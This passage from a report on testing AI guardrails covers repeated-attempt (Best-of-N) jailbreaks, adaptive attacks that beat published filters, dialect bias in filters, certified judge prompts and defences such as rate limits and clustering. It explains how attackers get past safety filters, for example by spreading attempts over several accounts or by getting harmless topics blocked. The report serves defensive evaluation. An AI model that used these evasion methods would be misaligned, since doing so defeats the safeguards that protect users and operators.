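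Zhang and colleagues found another error in their own early runs. They had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero, which only repeated a single attempt. They recommend counting the distinct answers to each request. A low count can signal this error but doesn't prove it, because a guard that returns the same refusal every time also produces a low count. They also check that the judge has scored every answer. Their scoring software counts a failed call to the judge as a safe answer, so an outage at the judge's provider would make the defence look strong.

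Coverage is unstable when successes are rare. When the researchers repeated the SAGE test on Gemma with different random choices, the success rate per attempt hardly changed (0.22% to 0.20%), but coverage fell from 15 requests to 8, so a single run isn't enough to establish a small difference between two strong defences.

If 1,000 attempts per request would cost too much, an operator can estimate the result. Feng and colleagues give a formula that starts from the coverage measured at n attempts:

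coverage at N ≈ 1 − (1 − coverage at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

They estimate α from the number of successes on each request, but two points on the curve are enough for a rough estimate. On Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard with normalisation had a coverage of 36% at 10 attempts and 78% at 100, which gives an α of about 0.46 and a coverage of about 92% at 1,000. The estimate holds only for the same requests, model and judge.

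This method can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues fitted a variant of it to restructured requests under SAGE. The fit predicted 55% coverage on Llama-3.1-8B for 100 attempts, but they had measured 67%, so they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. An operator should first check that the formula reproduces the measured part of the curve.

### Refusals by group, and delay

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* acknowledges that its measure of harmless requests allowed can hide unequal errors between groups of users because it is an average.

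In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured such errors in filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless picture descriptions from Standard American English into five other varieties of English. One open filter flagged 15.6% of the originals, 32.4% of the African American English versions and 43.8% of the Chicano English versions. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

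To check whether ordinary misspelling explained the difference, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard descriptions until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by an embedding model. Misspelling did not explain it, and they concluded that the filters reacted to features of the dialects, not to unusual text in general. A test with simulated typos would therefore have missed the problem. Retraining the filter on equal amounts of each variety removed the gap, at least on these machine-written examples.

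A filter can also miss more harmful content in some dialects than in others. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 0.2% of the harmless descriptions in standard English, but it caught 3.1 percentage points fewer harmful descriptions in African American English, and 4.6 points fewer in Jamaican English, than in standard English. An operator should measure both missed attacks and refusals for each group.

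The defence should also be tested in different languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a classifier wrongly flagged between 39% and 62% of harmless contrast cases in every language tested. These cases are harder than everyday messages, so the figures don't predict refusal rates on a real service, but they show how badly a classifier can misjudge the meaning of a text.

For these services, the groups should include dyslexic writers, people writing in a second language, speakers with different accents and people with speech impairments. Recruiting volunteers is better than guessing users' disabilities or backgrounds from their messages. Each group needs a large sample. If a guard refused 40 of 10,000 harmless requests from one group, the true rate would probably lie between 0.3% and 0.5%.

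An average can hide long delays. If 5% of messages go to a second check that takes two seconds, the average delay rises by only a tenth of a second, but those messages are noticeably late. The operator should also report the delay for the slowest messages and compare it between groups, because people whose writing or speech the system flags as unusual are likely to wait most often.

### Attackers who adapt

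Testing a defence against a fixed collection of altered requests makes it look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen to suit each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

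Four of the 12 were filters that screen for prompt injection. The automated attack's success rate exceeded 90% against three of them and reached 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. The attack received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, but a real service can withhold the score. Best-of-N beat the circuit breakers on 52% of requests and an adapted attack beat them on 100%, although the two tests were not identical.

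More than 500 people took part in a public competition, and together they beat the defence in every scenario. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human testers succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving testers full details of the defence. For an input-cleaning pipeline, those details would include the look-alike table, the decoding limit and the threshold for flagging a changed message.

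The results come from 2025 and mostly concern defences other than text cleaning, so they don't give an attack success rate for the pipeline described here. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also point out that failing to break a defence never proves it secure, so a low attack success rate means more if the testers had plenty of time and knowledge.

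### What a risk certificate covers

Some developers now offer a guard with a statistical guarantee on the share of attacks it misses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, from November 2026, starts with a general language model and searches for the instruction that lets through the most harmless text while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds with 90% confidence.

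The method tests each candidate instruction on attacks set aside for testing and calculates the highest miss rate consistent with the result. For a single instruction that missed none of 149 attacks, this upper bound would be about 1.5%. The bound has to be stricter when the search tries many instructions, because one may do well by luck.

The developers tested the guarantee by randomly dividing one collection of prompt injections 50 times and repeating the search each time, with limits of 20% and 30%. Every certified instruction stayed within its limit on new examples. However, stricter limits blocked more harmless text. With a limit of 10%, GPT-4o mini missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless texts. With a limit of 30%, it missed 20% of attacks and let through 86% of harmless texts.

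The certificate covers single messages drawn from the same mix of attacks as the test set. It explicitly excludes repeated queries and attackers who adapt. This is a large gap, because a guard with an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt would almost always let through at least one of 100 altered copies of an attack.

The developers ran a Best-of-N test only as a diagnostic outside the guarantee, making up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. The guard with the 10% limit let at least one variant through for no more than 7% of the attacks, while the figure reached 80% with instructions from two ordinary optimisers. This is encouraging, but the same strict setting blocked 42% of harmless texts in the main test, and an overcautious guard will resist repeated attempts better. Such a certificate covers only the success rate per attempt, so an operator should measure coverage separately.

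### Why most blocks can hit harmless users

When attacks are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate guard blocks will be harmless. Armstrong and colleagues' smaller evaluator caught 99.8% of hostile requests and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the rest. At those rates, if 1,000 of a million requests were hostile, a guard would block 998 hostile requests and 3,996 harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless |
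|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 998 | 3,996 |
| Allowed | 2 | 995,004 |

The guard blocks 4,994 requests, of which 3,996 (80%) are harmless. Catching the two attacks it misses would hardly change this share, but the false-alarm rate affects it far more. About a third of blocked requests would be harmless at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and nearly 98% would be at a rate of 4%.

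A false-positive rate of 4% is realistic for difficult questions. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that rate for a recent guard on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school test. Everyday traffic contains fewer such questions, so the overall rate should be lower.

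A Best-of-N attack can improve these statistics without helping users. If one attacker adds 10,000 copies, the harmless share of blocks falls to about 27%, but the guard still blocks the same 3,996 harmless requests. The operator should therefore count affected users as well as blocked messages.

One block is also poor grounds for closing an account. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has about a 33% chance of at least one block but less than a 1% chance of three or more, so repeated blocks are much stronger evidence of misuse. But this calculation assumes that every harmless message is equally likely to be blocked. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a person whose dialect triggers false alarms could reach three blocks quickly.

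### Limits on repeated attempts

A rate limit is the simplest response. On Llama-3.1-8B behind normalisation and WildGuard, 78% of scrambled requests succeeded within 100 attempts, 36% within 10 and 6% with one. Limiting an attacker to ten attempts would more than halve the number of requests that succeed. To spare ordinary heavy users, the service can count only blocked or refused messages towards the limit. It has to count refusals by the answering model as well as blocks by the guard, since many altered copies pass the guard and fail afterwards. An attacker can get round the limit by opening more accounts.

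The service can also look for many near-duplicate messages sent in a short time. This is fairly easy within one account, and comparing cleaned text should make scrambled copies easier to match. Harmless users also repeat themselves, for example when they keep rewording a question the model misunderstood, so the service should consider what the user is asking for as well as how similar the messages are.

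Comparing messages across all accounts makes repeated attempts harder to hide. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a system that does this by grouping similar messages with an embedding model. When a group reaches five different messages, a stronger language model reads a sample of them together. If that model classifies the group as harmful, the system blocks every later message that joins the group.

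The defence was tested on 35 harmful requests against two attacks that repeatedly refine a prompt. One attack's success rate fell from 77% to 0% and the other's from 80% to 9%. The defence also stopped the Best-of-N attack. Success meant only that the filter allowed the request, so these figures correspond to the 93 and 53 admitted requests in Zhang and colleagues' study, not to harmful answers.

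The system blocked 3.5% of harmless messages, ten times the 0.35% that the ordinary filter blocked on its own. Attackers who knew how the system worked raised their success rates to between 97% and 100%. A third adapted attack aimed to get harmless topics blocked. With 250 messages, or 0.1% of all traffic, it raised the share of harmless messages blocked by 5.2 percentage points. Sabolić and colleagues did not measure the system's running costs. They built it from general-purpose models, so a purpose-built version might do better.

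Escalating flagged requests to a slower check reduces false alarms but does not limit attempts. In the base-rate example, the service could send the 4,994 flagged requests, only 0.5% of traffic, to a slower guard. If that guard confirmed 99% of the hostile requests and wrongly confirmed 5% of the harmless ones, the service would block 988 hostile and about 200 harmless requests. Harmless requests would fall from 80% to 17% of those blocked, but missed attacks would rise from 2 to 12. The gain would be smaller if both guards made the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on similar data.

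| Response | Most useful against | Cost to harmless users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Many attempts from one account | Interrupts some heavy users | More accounts |
| Near-duplicate detection in one account | Scrambled copies of one request | Flags people who rephrase a question | More accounts |
| Near-duplicate detection across accounts | Attacks spread over many accounts | Blocked 3.5% of harmless messages in one test | Attackers who know the design |
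| Escalation | False alarms from a quick guard | Delays flagged messages | Cannot catch what the quick guard passes |

These responses work better together. For example, a suspicious group of near-duplicates could trigger the more intensive check instead of an automatic block. At the rate in Sabolić and colleagues' test, about 35,000 harmless messages in a million would then wait for a second check, but most of their senders would still get an answer. An attacker would also find it harder to get a harmless topic blocked, because the service would judge each message in the group separately. The operator should test this arrangement with attempts spread over several accounts, since a test from one account would mostly measure the rate limit.
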